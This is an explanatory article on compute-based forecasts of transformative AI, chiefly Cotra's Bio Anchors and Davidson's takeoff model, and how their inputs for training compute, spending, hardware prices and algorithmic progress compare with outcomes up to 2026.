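# How compute-based AI forecasts of 2020 to 2023 compare with what happened by 2025

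## How do compute-based models turn computing power into a forecast date?

Compute-based forecasters predict when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might arrive by treating computing power as the main constraint on progress. They estimate how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable system, project how much a rich developer could buy each year, and look for the first year in which the developer could buy enough. Two works shaped much of the discussion in the early 2020s. Ajeya Cotra released the first, a draft of more than 200 pages known as Bio Anchors, in September 2020. Tom Davidson published the second in 2023 and built it around a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model (the takeoff model, for short). Both wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI risk and wanted to know whether such AI could plausibly arrive within 10 to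 20 years.

Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others used the same idea in the 1990s, when they estimated the computing power of the human brain and asked when a machine of that power would cost $1,000 or $10,000. Their answers tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra argued that these forecasts left out the search for a brain-like program, which somebody still has to do even with a computer powerful enough to run one. Bio Anchors is largely an attempt to estimate how much computation that search would take.

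### The core calculation

Forecasters measure computation in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, the process in which the model adjusts itself over a huge number of examples. The totals are so large that forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. An increase from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, for example, is three orders of magnitude.

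Three quantities multiply together:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{dollars on the largest training run} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{algorithmic gain since the base year}$$

The first two give physical training compute. The third is algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is physical compute adjusted for this progress. To illustrate, Davidson writes in his report for Open Philanthropy that one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten FLOP with 2020 software.

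The models compare effective compute with the training requirement, which is the compute needed to train the target AI with the algorithms of a base year. Both models use 2020. Here the requirement stays fixed, and later algorithmic progress counts as growth in effective compute. Cotra instead let the requirement fall over time, but the arithmetic is the same. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a later forecast from a research group that tracks computing trends, combines the same parts, so the formula is not unique to Cotra and Davidson.

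Since the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add up once they are in orders of magnitude per year. The waiting time is then a division:

$$\text{years to wait} = \frac{\log_{10}(\text{requirement} / \text{effective compute today})}{\text{orders of magnitude gained per year}}$$

In a 2022 visual summary of Cotra's report, Epoch AI gave several reasons to base forecasts on compute rather than data or ideas. Researchers had proposed many successful deep-learning methods decades before anyone had the machines to make them work. Training compute had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, far more than algorithmic efficiency. Scaling laws, the empirical relations between a model's size, data and performance, suggested that more compute would bring predictable returns. Compute is also easy to count, unlike data and algorithms. These reasons don't prove that compute is the bottleneck.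 Cotra conceded to Filan that developers might be able to afford the computation but still lack the data or the training environments, in which case the forecast date would be too early.

### The six anchors

Cotra's target is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She told Filan that, more specifically, economic growth would become ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles in about two and a half years instead of 25. Her model estimates when a developer could afford to train a single model that would have that effect if copied and deployed everywhere. She used that date as a proxy for when transformative AI would arrive, and expected it to err in both directions. For example, a collection of specialised systems might have the same effect sooner.

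Nobody has trained such a model, so the computing power needed to train one has to be estimated by analogy. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into producing it. There are several possible answers, because evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years and each person also learns from birth. She used six estimates, called biological anchors, and gave each a probability distribution and a weight.

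Four of Cotra's six anchors depend on an estimate of the brain's speed. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had put it at around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, reasoning that each synapse fires about once a second and performs perhaps one to ten operations each time. Cotra then adjusted for the difference between brains and software. A transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which lowers the estimate by about one order of magnitude. But human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones (her example is cameras and eyes), which raises it by about two. Together, the adjustments give a model that needs ten times the brain's computing power.

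For the three neural network anchors, the requirement is that model's computation per second of experience, multiplied by the seconds of experience it needs. The seconds needed are the number of data points the model has to see, multiplied by the effective horizon length, which is how much experience each data point takes up. Scaling laws give the number of data points for a model with a given number of parameters (its adjustable internal numbers). Cotra measured the horizon length in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second, which is three or four words for a language model.

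The amount of compute needed for training depends heavily on horizon length. Training takes comparatively little compute if a model can learn everything important from feedback on its next few words, but much more if it can learn to run a research project only by attempting whole projects, since each attempt takes weeks of computation. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), a summary for lay readers, called horizon length the most contentious part of the analysis among its technical reviewers. Many long tasks can be split into short ones. For example, a system that writes good next sentences can write an essay without having trained on whole essays. Some of the reviewers thought this would be true of the most important tasks, which would make Cotra's compute requirement too high.

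The medians and weights below are those in the summary by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | Source of the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-based model, 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds per data point | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with a long horizon | 10³³ | 10% |
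| Neural network, medium horizon | 1,000 to 1 million subjective seconds (about 17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1 million to 1 billion subjective seconds (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | The true requirement is well above the anchors | – | 10% |

The medians include adjustments to the raw biological estimates. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs roughly 10²⁴ FLOP by that age. Cotra's lifetime median is about 10,000 times higher. One reason to distrust low values was that they implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, would already have been transformative, and AlphaStar plainly wasn't.

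The model combines the anchors by taking a weighted average of their distributions. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022), a sympathetic critique, describes a result with non-negligible probability anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP, after a small correction for amounts of compute that developers had already used without producing anything transformative. Cotra told Filan the spread was about 22 orders of magnitude. If the weights are added from the top of the table down, the total reaches half within the medium-horizon anchor, so the middle of the forecast depends heavily on that anchor.

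### From requirement to date

The other half of Bio Anchors forecasts what developers can afford. The forecast starts in 2025 because Cotra expected spending to jump before then and rise more slowly afterwards. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that spending on the largest training run would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the richest country's GDP, a ceiling she based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, levelling off after a fall of six orders of magnitude, and that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, also up to a limit.

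A simplified calculation shows how these rates produce a date. The requirement is 10³⁵ FLOP, a round number from the middle of Cotra's distribution. The starting point is PaLM, a 2022 Google language model that used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10.6 orders of magnitude below the requirement. The calculation ignores any algorithmic gain between 2020 and 2022. A doubling is 0.30 orders of magnitude, so spending adds 0.15 a year, cheaper hardware 0.12, and better algorithms (doubling every two and a half years) another 0.12, for a total of 0.39 a year. Dividing 10.6 by 0.39 gives 27 years from 2022, or 2049.

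This result is close to Cotra's own median partly by luck, since the sketch leaves out the jump before 2025 and all the ceilings. But it shows which errors change the date most. If the requirement is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by about two and a half years. If effective compute grows twice as fast as assumed, the wait drops from 27 years to between 13 and 14, moving the date to around 2036.

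The full model does the same for every possible requirement at once. For each year it works out what share of each anchor's distribution has come within reach, and adds up the shares by weight:

$$P(t) = \sum_i w_i \, F_i\left(C_t \times A_{i,t}\right)$$

Here *w* is an anchor's weight, *F* is the share of its distribution below a given amount of compute, *C* is the physical compute a developer can afford in year *t*, and *A* is the algorithmic gain by then. Suppose developers can afford 10³² effective FLOP. That covers most of the lifetime anchor's 5 percentage points and about half of the short-horizon anchor's 15, so the probability is already near 12% before adding the other anchors' lower tails. The algorithmic gain differs between anchors because a hypothesis on which training already needs little compute leaves less room to reduce it further. Cotra explains this in a passage that Rose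 Hadshar quotes in a comparison with the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament forecasts.

Bio Anchors gives a probability distribution only for the compute requirement. Karnofsky describes it as modelling uncertainty in all its parameters, which seems too generous. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* objects that hardware prices, algorithmic progress and willingness to spend enter as single numbers, so the final probability curve leaves out uncertainty about them. Hadshar likewise describes the doubling time of spending as a point estimate. The comment's author also thought the hardware forecast was too optimistic, and expected the corrected curve to be wider and later. One commenter replied that a wider curve also has a fatter early tail, and so should raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030.

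Published summaries of the forecast differ slightly. Epoch AI's summary of the 2020 draft gives a 10% probability by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Davidson, in 2023, puts the Bio Anchors median at 2053. Karnofsky reports more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled her original bottom line as roughly 15% by 2036 with a median of about 2050, rounded to avoid suggesting too much precision. These differences are small compared with the forecast's spread, which takes two decades to rise from 10% to 50% and does not reach 90% this century. Cotra thought the curve was probably too high in the early years, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could cause delays, and too low in the distant ones, because researchers might by then have found approaches that do not depend on scaling up 2020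 methods.

### What Davidson added

The growth rates in Bio Anchors come from outside the model, so even if AI could do half the work in the economy, the model's chip prices would keep falling exactly as before. Davidson thought this unrealistic, and his additions mainly let AI progress affect the factors that drive it.

Davidson began with a finer scale of capability, ending at AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. This is a higher bar than Cotra's, and he set its compute requirement one order of magnitude above hers, with a best guess of 10³⁶ FLOP using 2020 algorithms. His lower level was AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that using AI for the task would be profitable and that a firm could reorganise its work to do so within a year. The effective FLOP gap is the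 ratio between the effective compute required for the higher level and that required for the lower one. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude, which puts the 20% level at 10³² FLOP, though in the Open Philanthropy report he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

Davidson himself says the evidence for that number is thin. GPT-3 used about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's previous language model, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size, or five orders of magnitude, might cross the gap. The relation between brain size and measured intelligence in humans suggests a gap of about two orders of magnitude. If the last tasks require long-horizon training and the first 20% do not, the gap should exceed five. The difficulty of automating only part of a job suggests a smaller gap, because AI that can fit into a workflow without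 much rearrangement may already be close to AI that can do the whole job.

Davidson's second addition is faster growth in spending after companies and governments "wake up" to AI's potential, which he assumed would happen once AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. After that point, the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it hits a cap, world spending on computation doubles about every three years, and research budgets grow faster. Davidson also replaced Cotra's fixed trends in hardware and software with models from economics in which progress depends on cumulative research effort. Fitted to past data, these models give about five doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research. They give about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of research input, a figure called the returns to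 software research.

The feedback comes from AI doing research. If AI takes over half the tasks in some activity, people can concentrate on the other half, and output at least doubles. Output can rise further because AI workers may far outnumber the people they replace, but the remaining human tasks eventually limit it. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of that bottleneck, automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³, which is a factor of two to eight for half the tasks and four to 64 for three quarters. The model treats research like the rest of the economy, but adds limits from laboratory equipment and, in software, from the computing power available for experiments. At each time step, the simulation calculates effective compute, determines the share of tasks AI can do, adds that labour to research, and uses the resulting progress to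 calculate effective compute for the next step.

Without AI labour, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross. A more careful treatment of human investment lengthens this to about 12 years, and letting AI contribute to research and growth shortens it to about five. When Davidson drew all the inputs at random from their ranges 10,000 times, the median was about three years. It fell from five to about four because low training requirements rule out large gaps, and by roughly another year because AI may be able to automate hardware and software research more easily than the rest of the economy.

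With the best-guess inputs, AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks in 2044. The median across the random draws is 2043. AI reaches this point before 2030 in 10% of the draws, and has not reached it by 2100 in at least 10%. Davidson also considered running a trained system for longer on each problem instead of training a bigger one. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Including this trade-off moves the best guess about five years earlier, to around 2040.

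The takeoff model and Bio Anchors have almost the same requirements, so nearly all the difference between their dates comes from the takeoff model's structure. Davidson attributed about six years of the difference to AI speeding up progress and about two to faster growth in spending, while some other changes had the opposite effect. The feedback also makes the date less sensitive to the requirement. When he raised the requirement from 10³³ to 10³⁹ FLOP and widened the gap from three orders of magnitude to six, the takeoff model's date moved from 2038 to 2050, while the Bio Anchors date moved from 2043 to 2062.

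### Measured, extrapolated and judged inputs

Fairly little in either model is measured directly. Cotra had estimates of the compute used in past training runs, past chip prices, and a published record of how much the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell each year. Davidson had those and some shaky data series on research spending.

A second group of inputs extrapolates such data beyond the range anyone had measured. The neural network anchors take scaling laws that describe models far smaller than a brain and extrapolate them by several orders of magnitude. Cotra's price forecast extends a trend for decades, at a rate she chose as a compromise between the fast improvement of earlier decades and the slower pace of 2008 to 2018. She described her hardware numbers as the estimates "most likely to be knowably mistaken" (quoted in Hadshar), because she had not read the existing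 industry literature.

The rest is judgement: the weights on the anchors, the tenfold allowance for inefficient design, the horizon lengths, the ceiling on spending, Davidson's 6% threshold, and the size of his gap. Both authors were open about this. Davidson calls his assumptions about investment "hacky" in the Open Philanthropy report. When Cotra posted *Draft report on AI timelines* in 2020, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and supplied a spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own.

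Cotra put most of her effort into the distribution of training requirements. She spent less on the yearly gain from better algorithms, writing in a passage reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." She took the measured rate of progress for image classifiers and lowered it, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but cannot yet aim at a transformative model. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to lower it. Davidson followed her and kept a doubling time of two and a half years, which he called conservative. He estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring his date forward by two to five years.

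## Did training compute, spending and hardware prices follow the forecasts?

In 2025 the largest known training run used about 25% more computation than Cotra had forecast five years earlier. This was very close, given that the record had grown more than a thousandfold in between, but only because two errors nearly cancelled. Cotra expected the run to cost at least twice as much as it did, and expected each dollar to buy less than half as much computation as it did.

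### The forecast for 2025 and the outcome

Cotra assumed in 2020 that the largest training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion, in 2020 dollars, and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Those assumptions imply a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's defense of her forecast that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Spending on the largest run would have to double about every six months, which Cotra thought was in line with the recent pace and affordable for a company like Google. She argued that several companies were excited enough about deep learning to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run that showed little beyond promising research results. She also thought that developers had already trained unreleased models two to eight times larger than AlphaStar. She expected somebody to complete a $20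 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. Her conservative figure for 2025 was $300 million.

Cotra based her starting price for computation on the rental price of a V100, an Nvidia chip, and assumed that it would do useful work at a third of its maximum speed. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series on computing power in AI forecasts, lists the ways she thought prices could then fall: a factor of three from more efficient transistors, a factor of six from chips designed for deep learning, and three separate factors of two from cheaper production once chip designs settle down. These multiply to 144 over about 20 years, or a doubling of FLOP per dollar every 2.8 years, close to the 2.5 years in her model.

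This can be compared with Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any known model. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the training took 246 million H100-hours (an H100-hour is one hour's use of one Nvidia H100 chip) and cost about $490 million. It calculated the cost in two ways, which gave the same median. The first multiplies the hours by a rental price of roughly $2 per hour. The second adds the run's share of the chips' loss in value to the electricity bill, which is between $25 million and $62 million at Epoch AI's assumed prices.

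| | Cost of largest run | FLOP per dollar | Implied training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra in 2020, for 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Cotra's price revised in 2022, same spending | $1 billion | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |
| XPT superforecasters in 2022, for the end of 2024 | $35 million | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4, 2025 (estimates) | $490 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

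Before adjusting for inflation, spending was half of what Cotra forecast, and each dollar bought two and a half times as much compute as forecast. Adjusting for inflation makes both errors somewhat larger. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so Grok 4 cost around $400 million in 2020 dollars. That is 40% of the forecast spending, and each 2020 dollar bought a little over three times as much compute as forecast. Total compute doesn't change, because the adjustment lowers spending and raises compute per dollar by the same factor.

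Cotra's forecast of hardware prices was wrong mostly because of its starting price, since her rate of improvement was close to later estimates. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, which means price-performance improves by 1.32x a year. Epoch AI estimates 1.35x, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25x to 1.47x. In 2022 she explained why her starting price was too high. She had based it on the V100, which the A100 was already replacing when she wrote, and the A100 had two to three times the performance per dollar. Large companies also paid only a half to a third of the rental price she had used, and developers had learned to get about half of the maximum speed out of their chips.

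The Grok 4 estimates give a rough idea of how much of the error came from that last factor. Epoch AI's formula for converting compute into cost uses the H100's peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that speed, 246 million hours would yield 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the actual total of 5 × 10²⁶ implies that xAI used 57% of the chips' capacity. At Cotra's assumed one third, the same money would have bought 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 6 × 10¹⁷ per dollar, which is only one and a half times her forecast. More than half of the price error (on a logarithmic scale) therefore comes from better use of the chips. The 57% is a little suspicious because it is higher than the 50% that Cotra reported in 2022. At 50%, Grok 4 would have used 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the difference from her forecast would almost disappear.

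Cotra's 2022 revision made her compute forecast for 2025 much worse because it corrected only one of two offsetting errors. She raised her estimate for 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which with $1 billion of spending implies nearly eight times the compute of Grok 4. She wrote at the time that a billion-dollar run by 2025 looked "a little less likely" after the fall in technology shares. But she would have needed to cut her spending forecast by a factor of about eight to get the total right, and the largest run cost half of what she had forecast. The revised price was also too optimistic as a measure of what developers end up paying, since it assumed almost four times as much compute per dollar as xAI seems to have got.

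The Grok 4 figures are uncertain because Epoch AI inferred the number of chip-hours from xAI's statements about Grok 3, the previous model, and about how far xAI had scaled up training. Epoch AI calls those statements vague and the uncertainty significant. Both ways of calculating the cost start from the same chip-hours, so their agreement is a check only on the prices. If xAI used half as many chip-hours, the run cost about $245 million and used 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but computation per dollar would stay the same. The finding that Cotra underestimated what a dollar would buy is therefore fairly secure, while the near-perfect match in total compute could be off by a factor of two in either direction. The forecast would still be good in that case, since a factor of two is less than a year of growth at the rates since 2020.

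### Growth before and after 2025

Cotra's forecast has one growth rate up to 2025 and a slower one afterwards, and people comparing it with what happened have sometimes used the wrong rate.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. The table shows the yearly growth from GPT-3 to Cotra's 2025 inputs, the yearly growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and the yearly growth Cotra assumed after 2025.

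| Yearly growth | Cotra, 2020 to 2025 | GPT-3 to Grok 4 | Cotra, after 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 2.9x | 2.5x | 1.4x |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.4x | 1.7x | 1.3x |
| Physical training compute | 4.2x | 4.4x | 1.9x |

The measured gain of 1.7x is higher than the trend in hardware prices because the GPT-3 cost estimate uses the public price of a cloud V100, while the Grok 4 estimate uses cheaper rates. Some of the gain therefore comes from a change in how people estimate costs.

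In March 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, published a table comparing what Cotra and Davidson expected with figures from Epoch AI. It lists expected spending growth of 1.4x a year and price improvement of 1.3x. These are Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 (spending that doubles every two years grows 1.41x a year). Hadshar's page references support this. Cotra gives the six-month doubling of spending up to 2025 early in her report, and derives the two-year doubling much later, when discussing what companies might spend between 2025 and 2040. Alexander compares the slower rates with Epoch AI figures based on data from 2020 to 2025 and projections for the next few years. His table leaves out the faster spending growth that Cotra forecast up to 2025.

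Cotra's inputs imply that physical compute would grow 4.2x a year from 2020 to 2025. That is higher than the 3.6x Alexander gives for actual growth, and slightly lower than the growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4. But Alexander's figures put her forecast at about 1.9x a year, which makes her look wrong about something she got right. The table is a fair test only of her later rates, and there was hardly any data on those when he wrote.

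Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6x better every year, and that it actually got 10.7x better. The 3.6x is wrong, because the factors he lists (1.4x for spending, 1.3x for prices and 1.3x for algorithms) multiply to about 2.4x, which matches the 0.39 orders of magnitude a year in the simplified calculation above. He probably carried over the 3.6x from earlier in his essay, where it is the observed growth in physical compute. With 2.4x, the forecast was too low by a factor of 4.5 a year instead of 3. For 2020 to 2025, however, Cotra expected 4.2x for compute and 1.3x for algorithms, or about 5.5x together. That is too low by a factor of about two, and faster algorithmic progress, which the next section covers, explains the whole gap.

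The choice of years also affects the growth rate measured between record training runs, because the largest runs grow in jumps. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum analysis of future training compute, puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and dates its main training to 2022. On those figures, the record grew by about 8x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by 2.9x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Extrapolating from the first pair of models would have given about 10²⁸ FLOP in 2025, 20 times too much. Epoch AI avoids relying on a single pair by fitting a trend to many frontier language models, and gets roughly 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. Cotra's implied 4.2x lies inside that interval.

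### Two rival forecasts

The forecast can be judged against what else people believed at the time. *AI and Compute*, an influential 2018 post from OpenAI, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. If that trend had continued for five years after GPT-3, compute would have doubled another 17.6 times, growing about 200,000-fold. The largest run of 2025 would have used 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than a hundred times what Grok 4 used, and would have cost about $60 billion at the price xAI paid per FLOP.

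Few people expected the trend to last that long. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a 2020 forum post, calculated that without cheaper hardware the trend would lead to a training run costing between $100 billion and $1 trillion in 2025. The post called this unsustainable and gave a guess of $1 billion to $10 billion by 2030 instead. It argued that budgets could multiply quickly when AI research started from small academic sums, but not now that they had reached the scale of large corporations.

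The author also thought that GPT-3 was still on the trend, which is doubtful. In 2022, a team of forecasters calculated that the trend implied a training run costing $200 million to $1.5 billion in 2021, while GPT-3 had cost less than $5 million. Hadshar notes that later work with more data gave a doubling time of about six months. Doubling GPT-3's compute every six months gives 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, which is close to what happened. So Cotra's compute forecast did about as well as a simple extrapolation that used the later estimate of the trend instead of the famous one.

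These forecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on earlier forecasting questions. About 30 of the superforecasters answered each of the questions that correspond to Cotra's inputs. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, with a range of $10 million to $70 million that Hadshar treats as a 90% interval.

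These forecasts were far too low. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that developers trained Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 2024 on about 100,000 H100 chips each, possibly with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, that much compute would cost around $300 million, more than eight times the median forecast and more than four times the top of the range. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for spending and price gives 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the end of 2024, only slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in the year the superforecasters made their forecasts.

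They could not have known that, since OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023. Cotra had allowed for such delays. She forecast when a developer would complete a training run of a given size, and expected outsiders to hear of it some time later. Hadshar points out that the XPT question also covered unreleased models, but that the forecasters did not mention them in their written arguments. The forecasters mostly gave reasons why spending would level off: costs seemed to have been stuck at around $10 million for years, technology companies were cutting budgets, and DeepMind's recent results suggested that a shortage of text would limit language models before a shortage of chips did. One team wondered whether the recent spending had been about status.

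Cotra also reasoned differently from many of the superforecasters, who took the current cost of a large run and applied a modest multiplier. She asked what companies could afford if they came to believe that a much larger run was worth the money. She looked at the cash that Microsoft, Alphabet, Facebook and Amazon held in 2019, added what they might borrow against their market value, and concluded that a company could spend $100 billion on the computation for a single run by 2040. Her doubling time of about two years after 2025 comes from interpolating between two judgements, $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040, rather than from a measured trend.

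The superforecasters' figures for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years, while Hadshar gives Cotra's doubling time as 2.5 years for the whole period from 2025, since growth slows as spending nears its ceiling. When the Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' medians for spending, prices and algorithms into Cotra's model and kept her training requirements, the probability that a developer could afford transformative AI by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%, and the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090. Slower growth in spending was the largest single reason for these changes.

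Whether the hardware price forecasts were accurate depends on how prices are measured. Hadshar reported in 2023 that an Epoch AI estimate of FLOP per dollar was already outside the superforecasters' interval of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸, and that Cotra's revised figure was bound to prove more accurate. But Grok 4's 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which reflects rental prices and imperfect use of the chips, is well inside that interval and closer to the superforecasters' median than to Cotra's revision. The superforecasters may have been partly lucky, since several of them used an outdated Wikipedia list of chip prices and so forecast future prices that were worse than those already available.

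### What counts as the cost of a training run

The comparisons so far calculate the cost of a training run by multiplying chip-hours by a rental price. Measuring cost another way, or changing what counts as part of the run, gives quite different results.

Developers now train their models for longer. Among 38 language models released since 2020 that were in the five largest when they came out, Epoch AI found that training time grew by 1.4x a year, which is more than fivefold over five years. Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson left this factor out, but that is only partly right for Cotra. If spending means the cost of renting the chips, a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much, so her spending already includes the extra time. Run length becomes a separate factor if spending means the price of buying the whole cluster. Epoch AI uses that definition in its projections of how many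 large models developers will train, and lists run duration as a separate input. The choice of definition can reverse the verdict on Cotra's forecast. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips costs some $4 billion to $5 billion to build, so her $1 billion was too low by that measure.

Training times probably can't keep growing at this rate. A developer who wants a finished model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and algorithms. Suppose that the efficiency available at the start of a run improves at a continuous rate *g*. A run of length *L* that ends on the fixed date then achieves effective compute in proportion to

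$$L \, e^{-gL}$$

which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. With algorithms improving 3x a year and hardware 1.35x, *g* is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.40 a year, and the best length is 0.71 years. This agrees with the 8.6 months that Epoch AI reports. On current trends the longest runs would reach that limit around May 2027, though the 90% interval stretches from August 2025 to September 2029. At 5x a year overall, losing the 1.4x from longer runs would slow the growth of training compute to about 3.6x, unless developers made up for it with more chips.

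The argument assumes that developers choose run lengths in this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tested the underlying theory on past runs. The lengths of those runs were consistent with all but the shortest of the theory's upper limits, but the data did not support the theory itself, and two of its assumptions were false. Epoch AI also concedes that developers can add new chips to a run in progress, which weakens the reason for waiting. The limit suggests that one source of growth will fade at some point, and May 2027 is a rough guess at when.

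A developer's newest flagship model need not be its largest training run, so forecasts of the largest run are not always a good guide to its best model. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not published a figure for either model, but it charged far less for GPT-5, which suggests a smaller model. A change in training methods also gave OpenAI a good reason to build a smaller model. Until 2024, developers used nearly all their training compute on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI then found that it could greatly improve a model by using reinforcement learning to train it on problems with checkable answers. This second stage used so little compute at first that it could grow many times over and still use less than pretraining an enormous model.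 It also takes less time and compute on a smaller model, because the model has to generate a huge number of attempted solutions.

The largest training run is also a small part of a company's compute spending. OpenAI spent an estimated $7 billion on compute in 2024, and GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $400 million to train, or about 6% of that. The rest went to experiments, other models and serving customers. To separate these uses, Epoch AI converts the compute of each released model into dollars and compares the total with the company's reported research spending one quarter earlier, since a company pays for a model some months before releasing it.

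Cotra expected a whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, to cost two to ten times as much as the computation for its final run. OpenAI's ratio for 2024 was about 17, although that includes the cost of serving customers, which she did not count. This suggests that her spending forecast was too high mainly because companies divided their money differently than she expected. Several of them could have afforded a billion-dollar run by 2025 but spent the money on other computation.

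For the same reason, data centre construction is poor evidence for Cotra's forecast, although Alexander credits her and Davidson with having "more or less predicted the giant data center buildout". Cotra's input was the cost of one training run, which turned out lower than she expected while total investment rose sharply. Epoch AI found in 2026 that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, even though capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year.

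### Trends to late 2026

The year 2026 is the first test of Cotra's slower growth rates. Her forecast starts from 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and grows 1.9x a year, reaching 7.5 × 10²⁶ in 2026 and about 1.4 × 10²⁷ in 2027.

The hardware now going into service allows much more than that. *Slowdown After 2028* compares the roughly 24,000 A100 chips that trained GPT-4 with the 400,000 to 500,000 newer Nvidia chips due in 2026 at a site in Abilene, Texas, part of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. The Abilene system is about 160 times faster, which amounts to growth of 3.55x a year over four years, and could pretrain a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra's forecast does not reach that level until late 2028. If developers use such systems for single runs, her assumed growth rate after 2025 will prove too low within two years of taking effect, and the ratio of actual compute to her forecast will nearly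 double each year while the faster growth lasts.

Training compute may not keep growing at 5x a year. In a discussion of AI in 2040, a speaker for Epoch AI expected growth to fall below that rate within two years, and suspected that it already had, because data centres now take so long to build. When challenged about Stargate, he agreed that a developer could keep up the pace by using the whole project for one very long training run. Chip production is another limit, according to Epoch AI's work on the distribution of chips. The top developers can expand their computing power faster than the industry for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's total, but once they have most of it, they can expand only as fast as new chips are made.

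As of July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, a year after its release. It is more likely that developers have stopped publishing information about their training runs than that the largest runs have stopped growing. Zero growth would be below even Cotra's slow path.

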